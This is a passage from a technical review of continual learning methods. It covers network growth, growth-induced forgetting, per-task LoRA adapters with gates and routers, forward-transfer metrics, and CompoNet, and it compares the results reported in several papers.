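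With the same settings, NORACL ended with only 23,300 weights on Binary Split MNIST, where the five tasks are more alike. On Permuted MNIST, almost all the growth was in the first layer, since each scrambling of the pixels needs new input features, while on Binary Split MNIST the second layer grew faster. These patterns suggest that the trigger responds to what the tasks need.

A network that adds neurons only when a task needs them can still grow linearly with the number of tasks. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for a simplified problem in which each task is to link one random pattern to an answer. Every new pattern triggers growth, and after t tasks the hidden layer has about M₀ + (1 − γ)t neurons, where M₀ is its starting size.

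Raghunathan and colleagues also tested NORACL on 50 tasks of Permuted MNIST, starting from two layers of 32 neurons. It did better than a fixed network of the same starting size and one that had NORACL's largest final size from the beginning, so the timing of growth mattered as well as the amount. But NORACL's average accuracy still fell to about 48%, and they expect that a large network sized for 50 tasks would have done better.

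### A gate that every task passed

*Learning without Overwriting* (Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan, 2026) trains a separate small network, called a specialist, on each new task. A fusion module merges the specialist's features into a representation that all tasks share. A novelty gate determines whether the new task also gets 64 channels of its own in that representation, and it added them for every task.

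The method measures novelty by scaling the specialist's features to length 1 and taking the length of the part that no combination of the old features can reproduce. A score of 0 means the old features cover everything, and 1 means they cover nothing. The gate opens above 0.2, a low threshold because the new part then only has to exceed 4% of the total squared length. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, all nine tasks after the first scored around 0.7, so the network grew by the same amount each time.

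Bakshi and colleagues report a total of 28.1 million weights after ten tasks, a quarter of the 112 million that ten full-size ResNets of 11.2 million weights each would need. The total consists of ten networks of about 2.81 million weights each, including the first. The saving therefore comes from using smaller networks, and ten separate networks of that size would also take about 28 million weights.

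Even if the gate had blocked the extra channels for every task, it would have saved few weights, because the method keeps all the specialists anyway. In a five-task test, the version without the extra channels had 13.99 million weights and the full version had 14.15 million, a difference of about 1%. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that growth is at least linear for any sequence of tasks.

They also tested the gate on five artificial tasks whose overlap they controlled. It correctly recognised the tasks that repeated old ones and the task that was entirely new, at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. Recognising new tasks brought no clear benefit, though:

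| Rule | Average accuracy | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Never add channels | 98.3% | 115,000 |
| Add channels when novelty exceeds 0.5 | 98.1% | 127,000 |
| Always add channels | 97.4% | 138,000 |

The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs. A task can count as new by this measure without needing new channels, because its specialist already supplies new features and the shared parts can adapt.

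### When the enlarged network forgets

Without task labels, freezing the specialists' weights did not protect the old tasks. After ten tasks, accuracy on earlier ones had fallen by an average of 57.9 points, and overall accuracy was 22.3%. Ordinary replay did worse, at 16.2%, but each figure comes from a single run, and the replay network had fewer than half as many weights. The specialists stay fixed, but all tasks share the fusion module and the classifier, which continue to train. When Bakshi and colleagues removed replay and the other measures that keep these shared parts stable, accuracy on at least one of five tasks fell to 0%.

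Added parts can also make the network fail an old task. Suppose task A needs the output 4 for the input 1, and a frozen weight of 4 produces it. Task B needs the output 0 for the same input, so the network adds a second weight on that input and trains it to −4. The two weights now cancel, and the network outputs 0 for task A as well, even though the frozen weight has not changed. A task label would fix this by letting the network switch off the second weight for task A.

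Zhao, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, call this growth-induced forgetting. It occurs when a model gets more capacity and the whole enlarged model then runs on every input. They compared three ways of growing a ResNet-18 on four tasks of Permuted MNIST, without freezing any weights:

| Method | Average accuracy | Weights |
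|---|---|---|
| No growth | 66.6% | 11.2 million |
| Wider layers | 67.9% | 11.3 million |
| New modules beside the old layers | 42.4% | 22.2 million |
| New layers on top of the old ones | 37.3% | 19.9 million |

Wider layers did slightly better than no growth, while the other two designs lost more than 24 points. This comparison favours wider layers, because that design added only 1.2% to the number of weights and the other two nearly doubled the network. The comparison used a single random seed.

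Zhao and colleagues' own method, SparseGrow, widens the layers, prunes unneeded weights during training and freezes the important ones. It also trains the new weights on the current data before the next task arrives, so that random starting values do not disturb the network. On twelve tasks of Permuted MNIST, it reached 52.6% accuracy, against 45.6% for plain training. Freezing and careful starting values reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, as accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 21 points, compared with 57 for plain training.

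The problem also affects language models. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, started with a model of 253 million weights trained on Wikipedia text. Lok added 36 blocks to its 12 layers, which brought it to 857 million weights. A gate that started at zero scaled what each new block added, so the enlarged model at first gave exactly the same outputs as the original. Lok then trained it on books and, in some runs, on code.

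Lok measured the model's prediction quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Lok measured the added capacity by counting the independent ways that adjusting the 36 gates could change the model's output.

| Training after growth | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
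| New blocks on books, old weights frozen | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 | 36 before, 36 after |
| The same, followed by code | Books | 28 | 437–481 | 36 before, 36 after |
| All weights on new text, with some replay | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 126–128 | 36 before, 36 after |

The model kept the added capacity in every case but lost its earlier abilities. Lok concludes that forgetting need not come from a shortage of capacity, and that preserving capacity does not preserve what the model has learned. The evidence that the capacity survived is narrow because it covers only 36 gates, not the roughly 600 million weights in the new blocks. The loss of earlier abilities is much clearer and was similar across three random seeds.

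The damage in the first row occurred even though all the original weights were frozen, because the new blocks come after the old ones and change the output for Wikipedia text too. Setting the gates back to zero would recover the original model exactly, but the system would have to identify the input as Wikipedia text. The second row shows ordinary forgetting, because the blocks trained on books were then trained on code. Freezing those blocks and adding new ones for code would have preserved the weights for books, but choosing which blocks to run would again require a label for the input.

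Local Module Composition (Ostapenko and colleagues, 2021) chooses modules based on the input. Each module has a small component that scores how familiar its input is, and each layer mixes its modules' outputs according to these scores. If an input is unfamiliar according to every module's score in a layer, the method adds a new module to that layer. The method did well on the short CTrL streams without task labels. On sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, it found the right modules less reliably because it had many more to choose from. It added far fewer modules than a baseline that knew the tasks, but its accuracy was lower.

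## One small adapter per task on a pretrained model

Li and colleagues note that continual learning research has been moving from networks trained from scratch towards large pretrained models. Separate weights for each task suit this setting well. The pretrained model, called the backbone, stays frozen and is shared by all tasks, and each new task gets its own small LoRA adapter. The result resembles a progressive network with one very large first column and tiny later columns that have no connections to each other.

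### What each adapter adds

A layer of the backbone multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and computes

output = (W + BA) h

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 10. The product BA has the same shape as W, but the adapter stores only r × (m + n) numbers. B starts at zero, so a new adapter at first leaves the backbone's output unchanged.

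Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, use an image model with 12 blocks and a width of 768. They put rank-10 adapters on two matrices in every block, the query and value matrices, which help control how the model combines information from different parts of an image. Both matrices are 768 × 768, so the count is:

- 10 × (768 + 768) = 15,360 weights per matrix
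- 15,360 × 2 × 12 = 368,640 weights per task

The backbone has about 86 million weights, so one adapter adds about 0.4%:

| Tasks | Weights in all adapters | Share of the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 million | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7.4 million | 8.6% |
| 100 | 36.9 million | 43% |
| 233 | 85.9 million | 100% |

The number of weights still grows linearly with the number of tasks, but each adapter adds far fewer weights than a full network, which would take 1.7 billion weights for 20 tasks. Adapters can be small because the pretrained model already has general features, and each task only has to adjust them.

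An adapter's size relative to the model falls further as models get larger, because W grows with the square of the model's width, while an adapter grows only in proportion to the width. *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.36 million weights for a rank-8 adapter on T5-Large, or 0.3% of the language model's 770 million. The same kind of adapter on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, has 4.19 million, or 0.06%.

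If a task label is available, the system loads the adapter for that task, and its outputs on old tasks cannot change. Without a label, it can add up all the adapters or choose which ones to apply based on each input.

### Why summed adapters forget

When a system adds up its adapters, each layer's matrix after t tasks is W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_tA_t. This sum has the same shape as W, so a copy of the model that has finished learning can store only the sum and take up no more space than the original.

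However, every adapter then affects every input, so the system can forget old tasks even though their adapters are frozen. This is a form of the growth-induced forgetting described in the previous section.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured how much damage this does. They trained T5-Large on 15 varied language tasks, including summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis, with no task labels at test time and no data from old tasks. The score is accuracy for classification tasks and word overlap with a reference answer for the others. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier score. For one of their task orders, the results were:

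| Method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all tasks in turn | 7.3 | 47.6 |
| One frozen adapter per task, summed | 12.3 | 41.9 |
| O-LoRA: summed, with a penalty on overlap between adapters | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| InfLoRA: summed, with A fixed in advance to avoid the gradients of old tasks | 39.8 | 7.6 |
| O-LoRA with a gate on each adapter | 47.8 | 2.3 |
| InfLoRA with a gate on each adapter | 46.2 | 2.4 |

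Freezing the old adapters raised the score by only 5 points over training a single adapter throughout. O-LoRA and InfLoRA still add the adapters together but try to stop new ones from interfering with old tasks, which helps considerably.

*SPACE-LoRA* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps a new adapter from responding to the input directions of old tasks. Suppose the inputs of old tasks all point in the direction (1, 0), and A is a single row (a₁, a₂). After every training step, the method removes the part of A that responds to this direction by setting a₁ to zero. The adapter then adds nothing to the output for an old input such as (3, 0), whatever B contains, but it can still respond to (0, 2).

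Real inputs from old tasks spread over many directions, and protecting all of them would leave the new adapter nothing to work with. SPACE-LoRA therefore ranks the directions by how strongly old inputs point along them and protects only the top ones. In each layer, it protects just enough to cover a chosen share of the old tasks' sensitivity, a measure of how strongly changes along these directions affect the old tasks' loss. Yoo and colleagues varied this share on ImageNet-R, a set of 200 classes of objects in artistic styles, split into five tasks:

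| Share of sensitivity covered | Protected directions, out of 768 | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90 | 7.4 | 78.1% |
| 90% | 211 | 4.8 | 79.1% |
| 99% | 517 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

Training one adapter on all the data at once reached 82.7%. More protection reduced forgetting, but beyond a certain point it also made new tasks harder to learn. The unprotected directions are thus a limited resource, like free weights in PackNet.

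This may be why SPACE-LoRA fell behind InfLoRA on longer versions of the benchmark. It matched InfLoRA on five tasks but was 1.3 points behind on ten and 2.6 behind on twenty. However, it was 2.3 points ahead on a sequence of 15 language tasks. Yoo and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't guarantee zero forgetting, because old inputs lie partly outside the protected directions and a change in an early layer alters what later layers receive.

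Results for these methods vary widely between publications. O-LoRA scored about 71 in Liang and Li's tests and 37.5 in those of Yoo and colleagues, on what appears to be the same collection of 15 text classification datasets.

Accuracy also depends on how classes are grouped into tasks. Li and colleagues tested InfLoRA on five image datasets, first with one dataset per task and then with classes from all five shuffled together. Its final accuracy fell from 83.7% to 57.1%. The accuracy of SD-LoRA, which also sums its adapters but does not constrain their directions, rose from 69.0% to 73.4%, although its results on the shuffled tasks varied by almost 10 points between runs. A method that works well when each task covers one kind of image may therefore do much worse when tasks are mixed.

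### Gates that close on old tasks

GainLoRA, the method of Liang and Li, gives each adapter a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its contribution. A small network calculates the number from the input text. It averages the text's token embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to words and word pieces before its first layer, and turns the average into a number b. The gate value is

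a = |2 × sigmoid(b) − 1|

which is 0 when b = 0 and close to 1 when b is far from zero. Ideally, the gate for a new adapter is closed for every input from an old task, but there is no old data to train it on.

GainLoRA solves this by choosing weights for the gate network's last layer that are at right angles to the old tasks' features. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get b. If the old tasks' features all point along (1, 0), weights of (0, 5) give b = 0 for an old input such as (2, 0) and b = 5 for a new input such as (1, 1). The gate is then shut for the old input and 99% open for the new one.

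The method starts the last layer with weights at right angles to the old features. During training, it removes from every update to the gate's layers any part that would change the response to old inputs. It has to store the main directions of the old inputs, but none of the old examples.

The gains in the table above carried over to the larger Llama-2-7B, where gates raised O-LoRA's score from 39.4 to 51.1. When Liang and Li removed the geometric constraints but kept the gates, the score on T5-Large was 26.3, no better than without gates. The gain thus depended on keeping the gates closed for old tasks, which gates trained without the constraints did not learn to do.

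Gating adds a small network for every task, with far fewer weights than the adapter. Because the gate values change with each input, the adapters can no longer be merged into W, and every input has to pass through all the gates. Liang and Li also warn that the constraints may accumulate as tasks are added and make new tasks harder to learn. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues object that the gates can be subject to forgetting, so GainLoRA needs a second continual-learning method to protect them.

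### A router without training

Latent-LoRA replaces the gates with simple statistics. After each task, it averages the token embeddings of each training text, groups the resulting vectors into five clusters and stores the centre of each. It also keeps one matrix, shared by all tasks, that describes how the vectors spread around their average.

The router uses stored statistics to estimate how well a new input fits each task. If the input fits the sentiment task four times as well as the summarisation task, and fits no other task, the router blends the two adapters with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Nothing in the router trains by gradient descent, and the embeddings come from a frozen layer, so the stored statistics never go out of date.

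The adapters are also smaller. Latent-LoRA breaks each adapted weight matrix W into components ordered by strength and keeps the 32 strongest frozen. Each task trains only a 32 × 32 matrix that recombines them, which takes 1,024 weights however large W is. T5-Large has 144 adapted matrices, so a task adds 147,000 weights instead of 2.36 million. On Llama-2-13B, a task adds 82,000 instead of 6.55 million.

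These figures leave out the parts that all tasks share. The frozen components for T5-Large take about 9.4 million numbers if stored, the same as four ordinary adapters, though they can be recalculated from W. For Llama-2-13B, the router's shared matrix has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, or 26 million, the same as 320 of the small adapters. The method must also invert this matrix after each new task, which takes computation proportional to the cube of the embedding size.

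Rahimi Azghan and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately on the same 15 language tasks:

| Version | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Small adapters, summed | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| Small adapters, summed, with a penalty on interference | 33.3 | 12.9 |
| The same with the router | 48.6 | 0.01 |
| GainLoRA in the same test | 46.8 | 2.1 |

The router accounts for about 15 points of the final score. Routing was easy here, though, because the 15 tasks differ clearly in content and their embeddings formed well-separated clusters. Routing was much harder for the chest X-rays described earlier, and the trained selector made far more mistakes. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues expect problems when tasks have overlapping inputs, such as two sentiment tasks on different subjects.

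Tasks can also have similar inputs but require different kinds of answers. In *PROTOADA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on five tasks that used the same photographs but required different answer formats, from a detailed description to a yes or no. With ordinary fine-tuning, final accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 54.1% on a sequence where the images changed and the answer format stayed the same. A router that only compares images and questions may send such tasks to the same adapter.

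PROTOADA therefore also compares tasks by the typical length and regularity of their answers. The answers are unknown at test time, so a small network predicts these properties from the question. With this addition, PROTOADA reached 54.7% accuracy when the formats varied, 0.2 points below its accuracy with a constant format.

The method also lets compatible tasks share adapters. After ten tasks it had stored 111 million adapter weights, about 13% fewer than the 128 million it stored without merging common parts. The total was still rising.

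### Discarding adapters that a task doesn't need

LiteLoRA (Dieudonné and colleagues) tests whether a new task needs its own adapter. Like the methods that add capacity on demand, it tries to reuse what the model learned on earlier tasks, but it trains the new adapter before deciding whether to keep it. It builds on SD-LoRA, so it sums the adapters it keeps and needs no task label.

Each adapter has an on/off gate β that is either 1 or 0 and applies to the whole model. The total change to a weight matrix after t tasks is

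β₁ΔW₁ + β₂ΔW₂ + … + β_tΔW_t

where ΔW_i is the adapter for task i. Training on a new task has two phases:

1. The gate stays at 1 while the new adapter and the classifier train on the task, for 20 passes through the data. The old adapters and their gates stay frozen.
2. The new adapter and the classifier freeze as well, and only the gate trains, for a single pass. The loss now includes a fixed penalty for an open gate. If the old adapters can do the job nearly as well, the penalty outweighs the benefit of the new adapter and the gate closes.

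If the gate ends up closed, the method deletes the adapter for good.

A gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training adjusts a hidden score l instead. The gate is open when sigmoid(l) is above 0.5, that is, when l is positive. The forward pass uses the rounded value, 0 or 1, while the gradient is computed through the sigmoid as if there were no rounding. During phase 2, random noise added to the score makes the gate switch on and off, which Dieudonné and colleagues compare to a regulariser. They found that the method also works without the noise.

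They tested LiteLoRA on three image benchmarks without task labels, in three task orders each. The accuracy below is the average of the accuracies measured after each task:

| Benchmark | Adapters kept | Accuracy with LiteLoRA | Accuracy with one adapter per task (SD-LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 6, 7 and 6 | 82.8, 81.6 and 81.7% | 82.4, 81.6 and 81.3% |
| ImageNet-A, 20 tasks | 6, 14 and 13 | 65.8, 66.5 and 63.6% | 64.9, 66.3 and 62.1% |
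| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 5, 8 and 7 | 91.8, 92.6 and 91.4% | 91.7, 92.5 and 91.3% |

On ImageNet-R, 6 or 7 adapters performed as well as 20, cutting the added weights from 7.4 million to between 2.2 and 2.6 million. Accuracy matched or slightly exceeded SD-LoRA's in all nine comparisons. One likely reason is that fewer summed adapters interfere less with each other. Forgetting was lower than SD-LoRA's in all three orders on ImageNet-R, but higher in two of the three on ImageNet-A.

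The number of adapters depends on the order of the tasks. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, LiteLoRA kept 6 adapters in one order and 14 in another. The gate can only compare a new task with what came before, so a task that would need an adapter early in the sequence may not need one after a similar task.

Tuning may also explain part of the difference. Dieudonné and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the first order, which also has the fewest adapters on ImageNet-A and CIFAR-100.

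On CIFAR-100, increasing the penalty reduced the number of adapters from ten to one, removing them in a fairly stable order that started with the same task. Accuracy did not change smoothly with the number of adapters. On the first task order of ImageNet-A, it was 65.8% with either 20 or 6 adapters, but 62.2% at other settings that kept 10 or 3. The result for 6 adapters may therefore partly reflect a favourable setting, and a user with a new sequence of tasks would not know the right penalty in advance.

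Dieudonné and colleagues also warn that the method assumes no later task will need a discarded adapter, because the gate only checks whether the current task can do without it. Suppose a task involves recognising both wheels and windows, and the old adapters already recognise windows well enough to solve it. The method would delete the new adapter and what it had learned about wheels, and the model would have to learn wheels again for a later task that depended on them. They expect this to matter most when later tasks combine skills from earlier ones. Their benchmarks don't test this, since each divides the classes of a single dataset.

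The longest sequence had 20 tasks, too few to tell whether the number of adapters levels off. Even if it did, the model would keep growing, because each new class adds 768 weights to the classifier. Ten new classes add 7,680 weights, about 2% of an adapter.

### When the backbone is replaced

An adapter is trained for one particular backbone. Better pretrained models appear often, so a common objection is that replacing the backbone would make all the existing adapters useless.

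Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *GRAFT*. They reused adapters for Qwen2.5, a text model with seven billion weights, on Qwen2.5-VL, a model of about the same size that also takes images. The two models have matching layers, but further training has changed the features inside Qwen2.5-VL, so an old adapter receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

GRAFT translates the new features back into the old ones. It runs the same texts through both models and records the inputs to corresponding layers, X_old and X_new. It then calculates a matrix T such that

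X_new T ≈ X_old

This is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty to keep T stable. It requires no old task data, and the same T works for every adapter moved between the two models. An adapter's matrix A is applied to the layer's inputs, so GRAFT applies T before A and leaves B unchanged.

Training on a new task then starts from the transferred adapter. T stays fixed during training. Afterwards, GRAFT multiplies T into A, which gives an ordinary adapter that needs no extra computation at run time.

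Dinh and colleagues built a library of 28 public text adapters, selected the closest match for each of ten text tasks from written descriptions, and compared the result with training a new adapter from random weights. They also tried transferring the adapters without T:

| Starting point for the new adapter | Mean accuracy on ten text tasks |
|---|---|
| Random weights, averaged over four task orders | 82.2% |
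| GRAFT, averaged over four task orders | 83.3% |
| Old adapter without T, one order | 83.0% |
| GRAFT, the same order | 83.7% |

The average gain over random weights was 1.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 2.23. The largest gain on a single task was 4.6 points, and one task lost about 1 point. T added 0.66 of those 1.17 points, so old adapters also helped somewhat without any translation. On seven of the ten tasks, the reused adapter had only a quarter as many weights as the new one, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

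This is useful but does not preserve a library of learned tasks. Every adapter had to be trained again on data for its new task, while in continual learning the data for old tasks is usually gone. Dinh and colleagues did not test whether a translated adapter can still perform its original task without further training. They cite another method, Trans-LoRA, that addresses this by training a new adapter to imitate the old one on synthetic examples.

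The experiment also covered only one pair of closely related models, which share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) and have corresponding layers. Moving adapters to a different model family would first require matching the text pieces and layers. Dinh and colleagues also chose ten favourable tasks, for which the library already held a related adapter.

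## What a new task can take from earlier ones

GRAFT's gain of about one point is forward transfer measured by final accuracy, after training on the new task. The 2016 experiments with progressive networks compared whole learning curves instead, and the two measures can give different results for the same training run.

### Measuring transfer from the learning curve

Research on continual reinforcement learning mostly uses a normalised area. Let AUC_i be the area under a method's learning curve on task i, which is its average success rate over the training period, and let AUC_i^b be the same area for a network trained from scratch. Forward transfer on the task is

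FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^b) / (1 − AUC_i^b)

The numerator is the method's gain, and the denominator is the largest gain it could have made, since a success rate cannot exceed 1. The score for a sequence is the average over its tasks.

Suppose that success jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point in training, and that every network has learned the task by the end:

| Scratch succeeds after | Method succeeds after | Area, scratch | Area, method | Forward transfer | Difference in final success |
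|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of training | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% of training | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 10% of training | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 |

Final success shows no difference in any row because it does not measure learning speed. The normalised area has a maximum of 1 but no minimum, so one task that is easy to learn from scratch but that the method learns slowly can make the average for a whole sequence negative.

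A method's own restrictions also affect the learning curve. In PackNet, a late task has few free weights to train, and its success rate can drop when pruning removes some of them. Both effects reduce the area under the curve, even if the frozen weights hold features that suit the new task perfectly.

### Measuring what the old features offer

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, argue that a measure of transfer should leave such restrictions out. Their measure, k-shot probing, works as follows:

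1. After training on one task, they freeze a copy of the network's feature layers.
2. They train a simple linear classifier on these features, using only k examples per class from the next task.
3. They record its accuracy on the next task's test images and discard the classifier.
4. The network then trains on the next task in the usual way.

A fixed-size network with 95% of its weights frozen after nine tasks may learn the tenth slowly, because it has only 5% of its weights left to train. The probe does not depend on those free weights, so its classifier will do well with ten images of each new class if the frozen features already separate the classes.

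The result is an accuracy, not a gain over training from scratch, so a high value does not show that the earlier tasks helped. It can still rank methods by how useful their features are.

Earlier work had found that methods which forget less tend to learn new tasks less well. Chen and colleagues tested several training methods on six image classification benchmarks with task labels, and found that this conflict largely disappeared once they measured the features separately with a probe. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks, replaying stored images cut average forgetting from 54.6 points to 27.6. Accuracy on each new task straight after training was 2.5 points lower than with plain fine-tuning, so by that measure replay hurt transfer. But methods and runs with less forgetting tended to have better probe results, with a rank correlation between 0.79 and 0.85 on this benchmark (1 would mean identical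 rankings).

A smaller test on five CIFAR-10 tasks included EWC, which stores no old images:

| Method | Average forgetting | Probe with 10 images per class | Probe with 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1 points | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 26.4 points | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 22.0 points | 74.3% | 82.0% |

The order is the same in every column, although the margins of error overlap. The EWC result matters because the two methods that forgot least on the main benchmarks trained on all the old data. That extra data could both reduce forgetting and improve features, without one causing the other.

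The correlation was weak on one benchmark, where each of five tasks contained one class from each of 20 broad groups. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for networks trained from scratch, and 0.16 for pretrained ones with five examples per class. Retraining the whole network on the few examples, instead of only a classifier, gave similar results overall. Chen and colleagues also point out that remembering misleading old tasks should hurt, but they consider such tasks rare in practice.

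They did not test PackNet or any other method that freezes weights, so I am inferring from how PackNet works that it can score badly on the learning curve and well on the probe. The curve matters more for continuing to train with PackNet, and the probe matters more for reusing its features in another model.

### What each design passes forward

Designs with separate weights differ in what they let a new task use, and this choice largely determines their cost:

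| What the new task receives | Example | Weights added for task k | What runs for task k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden features of every old column | Progressive networks | About k times one column, with direct lateral connections | All k columns |
| Frozen weights, read through a mask | PackNet | None, but free capacity shrinks | One network |
| Whole frozen modules | MNTDP | Only the modules that are new | One path |
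| Final outputs of every old network | CompoNet | One module of constant size | All k modules |
| Starting values for its own weights | A fine-tuned copy per task | One network | One network |

Progressive networks need a lot of weights because they connect each new column to the many hidden features of earlier columns. With 256 units per layer, a direct lateral connection from one old column adds 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights to every layer that receives it. An old network's final output is much smaller, only four numbers in a robot task with four action values.

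A fine-tuned copy uses the old network only as a starting point, so an operator can then delete the original. CompoNet, like a progressive network, has to run all the old networks on every input, because the new network uses what they compute from it.

A new task can also learn less from earlier networks if it receives only their outputs. The progressive network that moved from normal to flipped Pong reused old image-processing layers, but the old network's choice of action would have helped much less.

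### CompoNet: combining the outputs of old policies

CompoNet, whose storage and running time appeared earlier, is a design by Malagón and colleagues for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a network that maps the current state of the environment to an action. Each task gets a new module, and all old modules stay frozen. The new module receives the state and the outputs of all the old modules. Each output gives the probabilities of the possible actions or, for a robot arm, the average values of its movements.

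A module has three parts. The output attention head proposes an action by averaging the old outputs, with weights that depend on the state. It computes

v = softmax( q Kᵀ / √d ) Φ

Here Φ is a table with one row for each old module's output. The query q comes from the state. The matrix K has a key for each old module, computed from that module's output and position in the sequence, and d is the number of entries in each key. Keys that match the query better get more weight, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

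The input attention head works in a similar way, but gathers information instead of proposing an action. It transforms the proposal v and all the old outputs, and passes on a weighted average of the results.

The internal policy is an ordinary small network. It takes the state and the information from the input head, and produces a correction that the module adds to v. For example, with three possible actions and two old modules:

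| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old module 1, weight 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Old module 2, weight 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proposal v | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| Correction from the internal policy | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Final output | 0.725 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

If an old policy already solves the task, the output head can give that policy nearly all the weight and the correction can stay at zero. If no old policy helps, the internal policy can learn the task by itself and override the proposal.

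Malagón and colleagues tested a new module with and without a useful earlier policy on the game Space Invaders. In one test, the module had access to a policy already trained on the same task and to four that produced random outputs. It learned faster than a network trained from scratch, and the output head gave most of its weight to the trained policy. When all five old policies were random, the module learned about as fast as a network trained from scratch.

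A further test shifted the useful policy's outputs by one position, so that copying it would always lead to the wrong action. CompoNet still learned much faster than a network trained from scratch, but a version without the input head did not. The last test placed one useful policy among up to 511 random ones, and the module still learned faster than from scratch. A real sequence would instead contain competent policies for slightly different tasks, and their outputs are probably harder to ignore than random ones.

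### What CompoNet costs

In the robot experiments, the query, key and value matrices of the two heads have about 23,000 weights whether there is one old module or 500, so every module is the same size. On image-based games, each module also has its own image encoder, so each task adds more weights. Malagón and colleagues tried replacing these encoders with one frozen pretrained vision model. In a preliminary test on a single game, most runs reached a similar final score, but training took more than twice as long.

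The arithmetic grows quadratically with the number of tasks because each module attends to all the modules before it. With the robot settings, the published formulas give about 160,000 multiplications for the fixed part of each module and nearly 4,000 more for every older module. Across all modules, these additional multiplications outnumber the fixed ones after roughly 80 tasks.

The measured running time did not grow quadratically up to 300 tasks, the longest sequence in that test, probably because the attention to all old outputs happens in parallel. The modules still have to run one after another, so running time should grow at least linearly with the number of tasks.

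### A comparison with fine-tuned copies

Malagón and colleagues compared the designs on three sequences, with ten random seeds and a million training steps per task. The Meta-World sequence consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a window or pushing a puck to a goal, and goes through them twice. The other two consist of ten playing modes of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The table gives the average forward transfer:

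| Method | Meta-World | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.21 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Progressive networks | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| PackNet | −0.67 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning from the best earlier task | −0.06 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The last row is a reference value based on the highest transfer to each task from any single earlier task. CompoNet exceeded it on all three sequences, which suggests that it combined knowledge from several tasks.

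Plain fine-tuning forgets earlier tasks, but saving a copy of the network after each task preserves performance on all of them. The copies have exactly the transfer shown in the first row. They ended with an average success rate of 0.99 on Space Invaders and 0.81 on Freeway, compared with 0.71 and 0.47 for progressive networks, which also forgot nothing.

For ten tasks, fine-tuned copies take ten networks' worth of weights, while a progressive network with direct lateral connections takes 55 and needs more computation to run. On the two games, the lateral connections used more weights and computation than fine-tuning and transferred less. On Meta-World the progressive network did better than fine-tuning, but its score of −0.04 is no better than that of separate networks trained from scratch, which is zero by definition. The lateral connections did not justify their extra weights and computation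 in any of the three sequences.

They could still help in other settings. Playing modes of the same game are very similar, which suits fine-tuning. The 2016 experiments included less similar tasks and found a small advantage for progressive networks. The columns in the newer comparison also started with random output layers, whereas the column for the real robot arm started with the old behaviour.

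CompoNet clearly outperforms fine-tuned copies only on Freeway. On Space Invaders, it scored practically the same and took more computation to run. Part of its transfer on the games may come from fine-tuning, because each new image encoder starts with the weights of the previous one. When Malagón and colleagues removed the output attention head, performance barely changed on Space Invaders but dropped sharply on every Freeway task after the first. Rewards on Freeway are rare, so having an old policy to imitate probably helps more there.

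PackNet's scores partly reflect its pruning schedule, as expected with a measure based on the learning curve. Its training on each task included 200,000 steps of retraining after pruning. On the first Space Invaders tasks, it reached high success rates but lost most of that success after pruning. On Freeway, retraining restored the success lost to pruning. This version of PackNet also needed the number of tasks in advance, because it gave each task an equal share of the weights.

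Its −0.67 on Meta-World has a standard deviation of 1.38, so the estimate is very uncertain. The difference between CompoNet and progressive networks there is also too small to mean much.

### Where transfer comes from in reinforcement learning

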